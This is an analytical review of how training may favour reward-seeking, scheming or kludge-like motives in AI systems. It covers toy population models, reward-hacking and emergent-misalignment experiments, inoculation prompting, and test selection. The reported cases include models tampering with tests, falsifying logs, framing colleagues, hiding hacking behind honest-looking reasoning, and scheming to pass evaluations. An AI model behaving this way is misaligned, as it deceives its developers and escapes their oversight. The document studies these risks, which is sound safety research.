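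For each environment, the toy model has three quantities. The propensity $p$ is the probability that a response is reward-seeking, $s$ is the average reward of reward-seeking responses, and $\ell$ is the average reward of the others, which the post calls the local skill. The expected reward is

$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell .$$

Each quantity is an S-shaped function of its own adjustable number, so it stays between 0 and 1. The following equations are a reconstruction from the post's verbal description, assuming that training follows the ordinary gradient of $J$:

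$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \alpha_p\,p^2(1-p)^2(s-\ell),$$

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha_s\,p\,s^2(1-s)^2, \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dt} = \alpha_\ell\,(1-p)\,\ell^2(1-\ell)^2 .$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ are "learnabilities", which set how fast each quantity can change. Reward-seeking spreads while it gets a higher reward than the local skill. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, and either can eventually reach a perfect score. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win either by starting with a higher reward and spreading before the local skill catches up, or by starting without an advantage and improving faster.

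Training in one environment can affect behavior in others through transfer. If the model learns to reason more about the grader in one environment, it also does so somewhat more in others, and skills can carry over too. Suppose there are $N$ identical environments and a fraction $c$ of the progress in each transfers to every other. The learnability is then multiplied by $1+(N-1)c$, so adding environments speeds up the learning of behaviors that transfer well. If reward-seeking transfers and local skills don't, reward-seeking wins once the number of environments exceeds a critical value.

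A simple case shows how this number depends on the starting propensity $p_0$. Let reward-seeking transfer fully and the local skill not at all, set all learnabilities to 1, and hold $s$ at 0.8 while $\ell$ starts at 0.5. Reward-seeking has to reach half of the responses before $\ell$ reaches 0.8. Dividing the equation for $p$ by the one for $\ell$ removes time and gives

$$N\int_{0.5}^{0.8}\frac{0.8-\ell}{\ell^2(1-\ell)^2}\,d\ell \;=\; \int_{p_0}^{1/2}\frac{dp}{p^2(1-p)} .$$

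The left-hand integral is about 0.83, and the right-hand one is close to $1/p_0$ when $p_0$ is small. In a replicator version, $dp/dt$ would contain $p(1-p)$ instead of $p^2(1-p)^2$.

| Starting propensity | Critical number of environments, ordinary gradient | Critical number, replicator version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 120 | 5 |
| 0.1% | about 1,200 | 8 |
| 0.01% | about 12,000 | 11 |

Under the ordinary gradient, reward-seeking that starts out ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments to take over. This relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, as the post reports for its own simulations. The replicator version would give a curve that flattens out. The post describes its model as resembling replicator dynamics with additions, but the difference can reverse the forecast. With 1,000 environments and a starting propensity of 0.01%, reward-seeking takes over in one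 version and fails in the other.

The model also differs from the replicator equation because fitness changes through practice and each environment has its own population, linked to the others by transfer. To let the environments differ, simulations in the post placed up to 10,000 of them at random points in an abstract space and made transfer stronger between nearby ones. The line stayed roughly straight as long as reward-seeking had an average advantage in skill and transferred at least as well as the local skills. The simulations rescaled the space separately for each arrangement, so only the slopes of the lines are meaningful.

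### What the toy model leaves unmeasured

Nobody has measured the learnabilities, the transfer between environments or the initial skill gap in a large training run, and according to the post, estimating them from existing runs is hopeless. The post instead proposes building small language models with a known skill gap and training them on single environments to see whether reward-seeking spreads along an S-shaped curve. A second experiment would test whether a larger set of environments lets reward-seeking win from a lower starting propensity. Until someone runs these experiments, the critical number is a hypothesis about the direction of an effect and can't be used to forecast a particular run.

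The assumption that improving the local skill has no effect on the reward-seeking skill seems especially doubtful, because a model that reasons about its grader would still need to be able to do the task. The post suggests letting improvement in the local skill raise the reward from reward-seeking, which would make reward-seeking win more easily.

Commenters on the post suggested that learning thousands of separate local skills may take far more of a network's capacity than learning one general habit, which would favor reward-seeking even from a very low starting propensity. But if reward-seeking still depends on the local skills, it uses extra capacity without saving any, and training might never select it. Accounting for either possibility would add to the model something like the circuit efficiency that plays a part in grokking. Another commenter doubted that general patterns are always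 learned faster, since a drive specific to one context might make the best strategy there easier to notice.

Commenters also disputed what counts as reward-seeking. One pointed out that the ability to transfer cannot define it, because arithmetic transfers well too. This limits what the model can establish, since its equations apply equally to any habit that helps in many environments, such as checking one's work. Another asked which distinction the post was drawing. The author replied that it was between taking actions that happen to earn reward and thinking about the grading process in order to optimize for it, and added that a reward-seeker might behave well or badly in new situations. The commenter then argued that this confuses whether an AI plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence.

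The closest measurements come from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, in which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how beliefs about the grader affect behavior. They fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents that described opposite grader preferences, then compared how the copies behaved. The models were checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one task, a model had promised its supervisor something and could finish the work only by breaking the promise.

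| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if it had learned that the grader rewards completion | Broke it if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If each response either follows the grader's preference completely or ignores it, the gap between the two columns equals the propensity in the toy model. That propensity would then have grown from 16% to 78%. On coding tasks, sensitivity to the grader also tended to rise during the run, while the effect of beliefs about other parties' preferences changed comparatively little. So the increase was probably not just a growing tendency to believe the documents.

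These results show that reward-seeking can grow during training, but they don't test the toy model's explanation. Two checkpoints on the promise task are too few to distinguish between growth laws, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare runs with different numbers of environments. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of inputs, so a single propensity for the whole model might not exist.

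### Goals left over from earlier training

The shares at the start of reinforcement learning depend on earlier training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how one stage of training affects the next. Their agents were small image-processing networks trained to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. Brown and Young then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first.

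The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fit. The agents were still drawn to features of the first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the shared feature more and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain this with a model of only ten adjustable values. In its simplest form, an object's value $v$ is the sum of the values of its color and shape. Training changes the features of the current goal at a rate proportional to

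$$(1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big),$$

where $\sigma(v)$ is the probability of pursuing the goal and $\tau$ is a fitted constant. The last two factors are the same $p(1-p)$ that slows rare policies under the ordinary gradient. Learning stops when $v$ reaches $1/\tau$, which was about 1.43 in their fit.

Suppose all features start at zero and learn equally fast. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond values of 0.72 each. If training then switches to a red cross, red already supplies half of the required value. Red and cross split the rest, so red rises to 1.07 and cross reaches only 0.36, while diamond stays at 0.72. Cross would have reached 0.72 if the agent had trained only on the red cross. As with a learned shortcut, red's existing value removes some of the error that would have trained cross.

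The full model also allows some features to be learned faster than others and training on one feature to affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 constants to agents with one training stage and used them to predict the choices of agents with two. The average distance between the predicted and observed probabilities was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for random guessing and 0.264 for a version of the model that ignored the first stage. A version that treated both stages as simultaneous had an error of 0.202, so the order of the stages contributed little to the accuracy.

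The successful model is not a replicator equation, because feature values add together, a feature can grow from zero, and one feature can gain without another losing. Selection also stops once the agent pursues its current goal reliably, so values that no longer earn reward can persist indefinitely. Brown and Young tested only one network design, one learning algorithm and one random seed per training sequence, and maze agents are far simpler than language models. In their mazes, however, the goals an agent had when it entered a new stage of training helped determine its goals at the end, even when the reward in that stage was the same.

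## Whether aligned or misaligned solutions are favored

Two solutions can earn the same reward in training and act differently afterward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right. An agent that looked for the coin would have earned just as much, and researchers could have told the two apart only by testing them on a level with the coin somewhere else.

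Here, a solution is aligned if it keeps doing what its developers intended in situations that training did not cover, and misaligned if it earns reward in training but does something else in those situations. Reward depends only on behavior during training, so it cannot favor a solution for being aligned. The aligned solution wins only if it earns more reward or has some other advantage, such as a head start.

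### The behavioral selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) apply this reasoning to the motives of AI systems. The competitors in their model are cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. One example is a pattern that makes a robot grab trash whenever trash comes into view. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions depend on it across many contexts. As an illustration, they suggest removing the pattern and measuring how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change. This is a form of ablation, so it shares the weakness that the rest of the network may compensate for what was removed.

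A motivation, in their sense, is a pattern that favors whatever actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. The term describes behavior, and they don't claim that a network contains a separate part for each motivation.

To predict which motives training favors, they draw a causal graph. For a coding agent, a simplified version is

$$\text{actions} \to \text{tests passed and grader's score} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence after training} \to \text{long-term results}.$$

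Reward strengthens the patterns that led to the rewarded actions, which gives those patterns influence once developers deploy the AI. A motive is fit if pursuing it increases the motive's influence. Whether it does can depend on what the AI is able to do. Suppose an AI wants a high reward number in its log files. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, doing so also raises the reward used in training, which strengthens the motive. But if it can edit the log directly, it can raise the number without changing the reward used in training, so the edit doesn't strengthen the motive.

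Mallen and Shlegeris identify three classes of motive that earn the maximum reward in this graph:

| Class | What it pursues | Likely behavior after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Influence after training, or a close cause of it such as reward | Continuing to do whatever seems likely to be rewarded or selected |
| Schemers | A long-term result, with influence as a means to it | Trying to gain lasting power, which helps with almost any long-term goal |
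| Kludges | Many narrow aims that together produce high reward | Anything from familiar habits to seeking power, depending on the aims |

According to a later clarification of the model, ideal versions of all three would behave identically in training. The distinction matters because they would behave differently elsewhere. For example, if an AI cheats on a coding test because it wants reward, a more capable version might find entirely new ways to get reward. This is less likely if the AI cheats out of a habit tuned to the training tasks.

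In more realistic conditions, the classes differ in fitness. Developers might truthfully offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful, to see whether it accepts. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, whereas an AI that wanted influence after training would refuse. Schemers may give up some influence when another route to their goal looks better, and they can lose it by misjudging whether they are being tested. Kludges do worse in unfamiliar training environments, where they have no suitable habit yet. A general motive gains from success in every environment, which is why reward-seeking benefits from variety in the earlier toy model. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one narrow motive for each may be enough.

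### Flawed rewards

The motive that developers intend is usually not among the maximally fit ones, because rewards have flaws. Suppose 2% of an agent's coding tasks have faulty tests that correct code fails. An agent with the intended motive earns nothing on those tasks, while one motivated to pass tests by any means earns the full reward of 1. If they do equally well on the other tasks, the second agent's average reward is 0.02 higher.

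If the test-passing motive starts with 1% of the influence and the intended motive with 99%, the test-passing motive reaches one half after about 230 time units under the replicator equation with reward as fitness. Under the ordinary gradient for a mixture of policies, it takes about 2,700. Repairing half of the faulty tests would double both times, but the test-passing motive would still prevail.

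Training may end long before behavior becomes maximally fit. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect dangerously capable AIs to reach that point, because developers won't optimize their behavior arbitrarily hard. They note that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without picking up certain forms of cheating that would have increased their reward, because the models never tried them.

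The intended motive could also survive if it is combined with a narrow habit of gaming faulty tests. An agent that has this habit but follows its developers' intent on 98% of tasks earns as much reward as the test-passing agent. A model with only two competitors leaves out this combination, so it overstates how completely a small flaw displaces the intended motive. Whether the combination counts as aligned depends on where else the habit appears.

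### Motives that earn the same reward

If two motives earn the same average reward, selection favors neither, as with the tied policies described earlier. If the aligned motive starts ahead, its lead would persist under the replicator equation and could grow under the ordinary gradient.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian updating and call everything besides behavioral selection an "implicit prior". They describe this as a catch-all, and in population terms it combines quite different effects. Imitating human text before reinforcement learning gives some motives a head start, as does making the intended motive familiar to the AI, for example through a written specification of how it should behave. Simplicity may provide either a head start or a lasting advantage. It depends on all the weights needed to pursue a goal, so a goal that is short to state may still need a lot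 of circuitry.

Speed is harder to classify as part of selection or part of the prior. Fitness-seekers save time by skipping the reasoning from "I want power later" to "I should earn reward now", which favors them over schemers. A commenter on the post pointed out that if slowness only matters because it lowers reward, it belongs with selection. The reply was that some speed effects don't work through reward. For example, the number of layers in a transformer limits how many steps of computation it can do in sequence before producing each word.

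Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives another reason to expect fitness-seekers. A schemer needs machinery for recognizing when it should stop pursuing reward. If that situation never arises in training, the machinery goes unused and may atrophy, leaving a fitness-seeker. Weight decay could cause this atrophy, but perhaps very slowly. With a learning rate of one millionth and a decay strength of 0.1, weights that receive no gradient shrink by only 0.1% in 10,000 steps. Faster atrophy would require something else, such as training on other tasks that overwrites the same weights.

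### Counting arguments

The counting argument is that training is more likely to produce a schemer than a fitness-seeker because there are far more ways to be a schemer. There are many possible long-term goals, and an AI with almost any of them has a reason to earn reward in training so that it can pursue the goal later. Mallen and Shlegeris list this argument as a consideration in favor of scheming and refer to a longer discussion by Joe Carlsmith. A commenter replied that counting arguments are invalid unless they are grounded in the network's own prior, meaning how readily training arrives at each solution.

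The reply's arithmetic is correct. A class's initial share of influence is the number of goals in it times their average share. If a million scheming goals each have a billionth of the influence, together they have 0.1%, and a single reward-seeking motive with 1% has ten times as much. The count also depends on how finely we divide goals. If we split "wants paperclips" into a thousand goals, one for each size of paperclip, we count a thousand scheming goals instead of one, even though the network hasn't changed.

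Even the total starting share of each type of motive may not determine which type wins. Suppose 1,000 scheming goals start with 0.01% each, a reward-seeking motive starts with 1%, and less rewarded behaviors have the other 89%. If the schemers and the reward-seeker get the same top reward, the replicator equation preserves the 10-to-1 ratio between them, and the schemers end up with 91%. Under the ordinary gradient, each scheming goal is so rare that it hardly grows. By the time the less rewarded behaviors are down to 1%, the ratio of schemers to reward-seeker has fallen to about 4 to 1. In the long run the reward-seeking motive takes over completely, because it started as the most common single motive among those with the top reward.

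This calculation treats every goal as a separate competitor. In a real network, scheming to make paperclips and scheming to make staples would probably share most of their circuitry. Strengthening one would then strengthen the other, and the schemers might grow together as a single motive would. Any effect of the number of possible goals would therefore depend on how the network represents them.

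### Objections to the model

Oliver Habryka recommended the post but thought it omitted reflection, which he expects to be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. An AI that thinks about its own motives might revise them for reasons unrelated to reward. The later clarification accepts this and says reflection might even be the dominant cause of those motives.

Another commenter asked what happens if an AI keeps learning after its release. The reply was to predict its motives at a particular time, taking into account everything that has affected them by then. This fixes the definition but makes forecasting harder. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes how one running copy of an AI might adopt an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or because of an ambitious assignment, and pass it to other copies through shared memory, so the goal might need to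 arise only once. This would be a second selection process, in which fitness is how readily a motive spreads from copy to copy. A motive that earned little reward in training could do well in it.

Developers also teach motives through text. According to a commenter, Anthropic trains its models on documents about those models, and OpenAI teaches its models a written specification. The commenter thought this was the most promising method but didn't fit the framework well. The reply was that the causal graph can include such methods, though the selection mechanism might be complicated. In a population equation, teaching a motive through text would resemble mutation more than selection, because it can strengthen a motive that has earned no reward.

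Mallen and Shlegeris also note that an AI might learn early in training that one way of cheating gets punished, and so never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Its final motives would then depend on the order of events in training, and they concede that their model would not predict motives well if such effects are strong.

A more basic limitation is that their definition of a motive can fit any behavior. They acknowledge this in a footnote and consider it useful, since it lets one framework cover both goals and habits. But the model can therefore be made to fit any outcome afterward, much as a replicator equation can when fitness is defined as observed growth. To make a prediction that could fail, a researcher has to specify the causal graph, the competing motives and their initial shares in advance.

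### Broad against narrow misalignment

Fine-tuning experiments provide some evidence about which solutions training favors when several fit the data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, a phenomenon researchers call emergent misalignment. A narrow solution, writing insecure code but otherwise behaving as before, would also have fit the training data, so something must favor the broader solution.

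Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can learn a narrow solution if training also penalizes changes in its behavior on other topics. They concluded that the broad solution is more stable when they disturb the weights and more efficient, meaning that it lowers the loss more for a change of a given size. Efficiency also helps explain grokking, but it favors the circuit that developers would want in that case and the more general form of misbehavior in this one.

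*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning schedules, but on only one combination of model and training topic. None made the model better aligned in general without also giving a higher training loss. This fits the idea that the broad solution has an advantage, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that more effective training of any kind causes more misalignment.

*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that using longer prompts in the standard test for emergent misalignment substantially changed the measured misalignment of two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. A change in the score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a different solution has taken over.

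### Misalignment that accompanies reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by tampering with a test instead of solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied its side effects in coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its models. According to the summary of their results in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026), models that learned to reward hack became misaligned across all the evaluations, including tests of sabotage and of cooperation with malicious people.

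Reward explains the hacking but not the cooperation with malicious people, which was not part of the coding tasks. The wider misalignment may have grown by hitchhiking, because it shared weights with something that earned reward. If so, its extent should vary between models, depending on how closely their weights connect the two.

The outcome does vary. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They gave some models prompts that described possible hacks and included an instruction not to use them. They first trained others on about 70,000 invented documents describing the hacks. The table gives misalignment rates for some of the runs that learned to hack. The runs in the first two rows were among the most misaligned of their kind.

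| Model | Source of knowledge about hacks | Average over six tests | Test of framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, two runs | Documents | 12.8% and 10.0% | 65% and 39% |
| Olmo 32B, two runs | Documents | 6.3% and 5.7% | 25% and 15% |

Most of the misalignment came from a single test. The documents alone had already made Olmo 32B more misaligned, so reinforcement learning wasn't the only cause. Golechha and colleagues compared these models with others that went through the same training but could not hack. The increase in misalignment was clear for the 32B model but less clear for the 7B model, whose comparison run had also become slightly more misaligned.

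They also found that a penalty for moving away from the original model's behavior could change the models' written reasoning. Models trained with the penalty still learned to hack, but their reasoning more often described an honest attempt, so counting openly stated intentions to hack would have missed much of the hacking. These models also showed less of the wider misalignment.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of coding environments, without using documents or telling the models about any hacks. Both models discovered hacks by themselves. On the six misalignment tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, scores were close to zero before and after training, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed both times. Fine-tuning on harmful examples did produce emergent misalignment in both models.

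Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to create the missing connection by telling the model, partway through training, that hacking was evil and that it must never do it. Hacking and reward fell briefly and then recovered, but the wider misalignment still didn't appear. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that invented documents may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a trait of a malicious character. Without the documents, their models seem to have learned separate tricks. The models hacked often in situations that resembled training, but in unfamiliar ones they tended to try one exploit and stop.

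This looks more like a kludge than a general desire for reward, but another measurement points partly the other way. Højmark and colleagues applied their test of beliefs about the grader to two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research had trained from the same two starting models. In the GPT-OSS version, copies with opposite beliefs about the grader's preferred coding style differed in behavior by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before the reward-hacking training. The gap changed much less in the Kimi version. Following a grader's preferred coding style isn't a trick for passing tests, so the GPT-OSS model had learned something more general than a list of hacks.

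### Inoculation prompting

Developers can reduce the pressure toward misaligned motives by repairing the reward or by changing the instructions so that the rewarded behavior counts as obedience. Researchers call the second method inoculation prompting. For example, developers might tell a model during training to pass the tests by any means, then omit that instruction at deployment. In the earlier example with faulty tests, a model that wants to follow instructions would now earn as much reward as one that wants to pass tests by any means. The difference in reward falls from 0.02 to zero, and the instruction-following motive keeps its initial advantage.

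*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, sketches a mathematical model of the effect. A simple version, reconstructed from its description, is

$$\Delta T = k\,(T^* - T_s),$$

where $T_s$ is how strongly the model shows a trait under the instruction before training, $T^*$ is the level that training pushes it toward, and $k$ is the fraction of the change that carries over when the instruction is absent.

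Suppose a language model flatters users in 10% of its answers and training rewards flattery until the rate is 90%. If an instruction to flatter raises the rate to 80% before training, training has to add only 10 points. With $k = 0.8$, 8 of those points carry over, so flattery without the instruction rises to 18%. The drawback is that desired traits also carry over incompletely when $k$ is below 1. If training under the instruction raises correct answers from 40% to 90%, only 40 of those 50 points remain without it. The mathematical model also implies that instructions that draw out the unwanted trait more strongly should protect better against it, and the paper reports that they do.

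Inoculation doesn't necessarily eliminate the trait. A different paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code while telling them that they were malicious and evil. The models then rarely showed broader misalignment under ordinary prompts. But telling them that they were evil easily brought the misalignment out, and even an instruction to write secure code did so to some degree. A trait that nearly vanishes in ordinary use can therefore keep a large share in other contexts, and a single share for the whole model would hide this.

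Inoculation has also worked in reinforcement learning. Yudelson and Ivanov list three methods that prevented the wider misalignment in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment: inoculation, preventing the hacking, and varied safety training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared inoculation with two kinds of penalty for detected hacking in a small Qwen model, and the best interventions performed about as well as training in an environment that could not be hacked. Unlike penalties, inoculation doesn't require developers to detect the hacking, but they do have to know which behavior to ask for.

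### Reasoning about rewards in frontier models

Commercial models increasingly reason about how developers grade or monitor them. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked this during part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The share of responses to alignment tests that mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no alignment tasks. Broader reasoning about grading and oversight also increased on ability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, since on one test such reasoning became steadily more common while the overall length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

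What happened during later alignment training depended on the test. The table compares o3 at the end of this stage with the released model.

| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Questions where a high score would block deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Temptation to falsify logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

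Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the last row reflects a model that learned to act well for good reasons or one that stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. A population model whose shares come from visible reasoning would show the bad motive as nearly extinct in both cases.

The rising frequency also doesn't show that reasoning about graders earned more reward. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in this part of training, so it can't easily explain the increase. Reasoning about graders might help a model work out what an unclear task requires, or it might have spread along with some other useful habit. Comparing the rewards of responses with and without this reasoning, on the same prompts, would give a first estimate of its fitness.

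Schoen and Nitishinskaya report similar increases in more recent OpenAI training runs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a detector that reads the model's internal activity found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than Højmark and colleagues' own experiments with o3.

### Selection among whole models

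Developers also select among finished models, by testing them and then releasing, retraining or discarding them. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that this can work against selection during training. An AI that cheats for reward may do well in training but fail a test that its developers kept separate from training. An AI that aims to be deployed has a reason to pass that test, whatever its other goals.

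Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 50 are aligned, 45 are visibly misaligned and 5 are undetectably misaligned. Aligned and undetectably misaligned models pass a test 90% of the time, and visibly misaligned ones pass 10% of the time. After two independent rounds of testing, about 45 models remain, of which 90% are aligned, 9% undetectably misaligned and 1% visibly misaligned. Testing has cut the share of misaligned models from 50% to 10%. But the ratio of aligned to undetectably misaligned models is still 10 to 1, because selection between those two groups is neutral. If developers retrain the models that fail until they pass, the ratio could fall. Redwood Research warns that training against visible reward-seeking may produce motives that are harder to notice.

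Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated repeated testing over many generations of models. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test signal $a$ and a true value $v$. A belief counts as deceptive if it helps on the test ($a>0$) but does harm ($v<0$), so the term implies no intention to deceive. Models with higher test scores are more likely to be copied. If $p_i$ is the share of models of type $i$, $F_i$ their score and $\beta$ the strength of selection, the expected share in the next generation is

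$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,e^{\beta F_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\beta F_j}} .$$

This is the replicator equation for separate generations. Unlike circuits, these models really do reproduce.

The result depended mainly on $\rho$, the correlation between test signal and true value. In the simplest version, the initial proportion of deceptive beliefs is

$$\frac14 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi},$$

which is 25% when the test says nothing about value and about 10% when $\rho = 0.8$. With $\rho=0$, selection raised the average proportion to 34.7%. With a perfect correlation, there were no deceptive beliefs. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner, and the final proportion stayed between 19% and 21.4% across the strengths tested.

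In another version, beliefs came from a beneficial, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, 31.8% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Selection may not account for the whole increase, because beliefs from the other clusters can also happen to be harmful and score well.

Eicher then tried three remedies. On its own, updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' average true value. Gradually raising $\rho$ reduced deception but also lowered test scores. Combining both with mutation, which supplied new beliefs, reduced the proportion of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 percentage points and raised true value without a significant loss in scores. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. The simulation also raises $\rho$ by assumption. Real developers would have to improve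 their tests to raise it, and they could estimate it only by comparing test results with how models behave after release.
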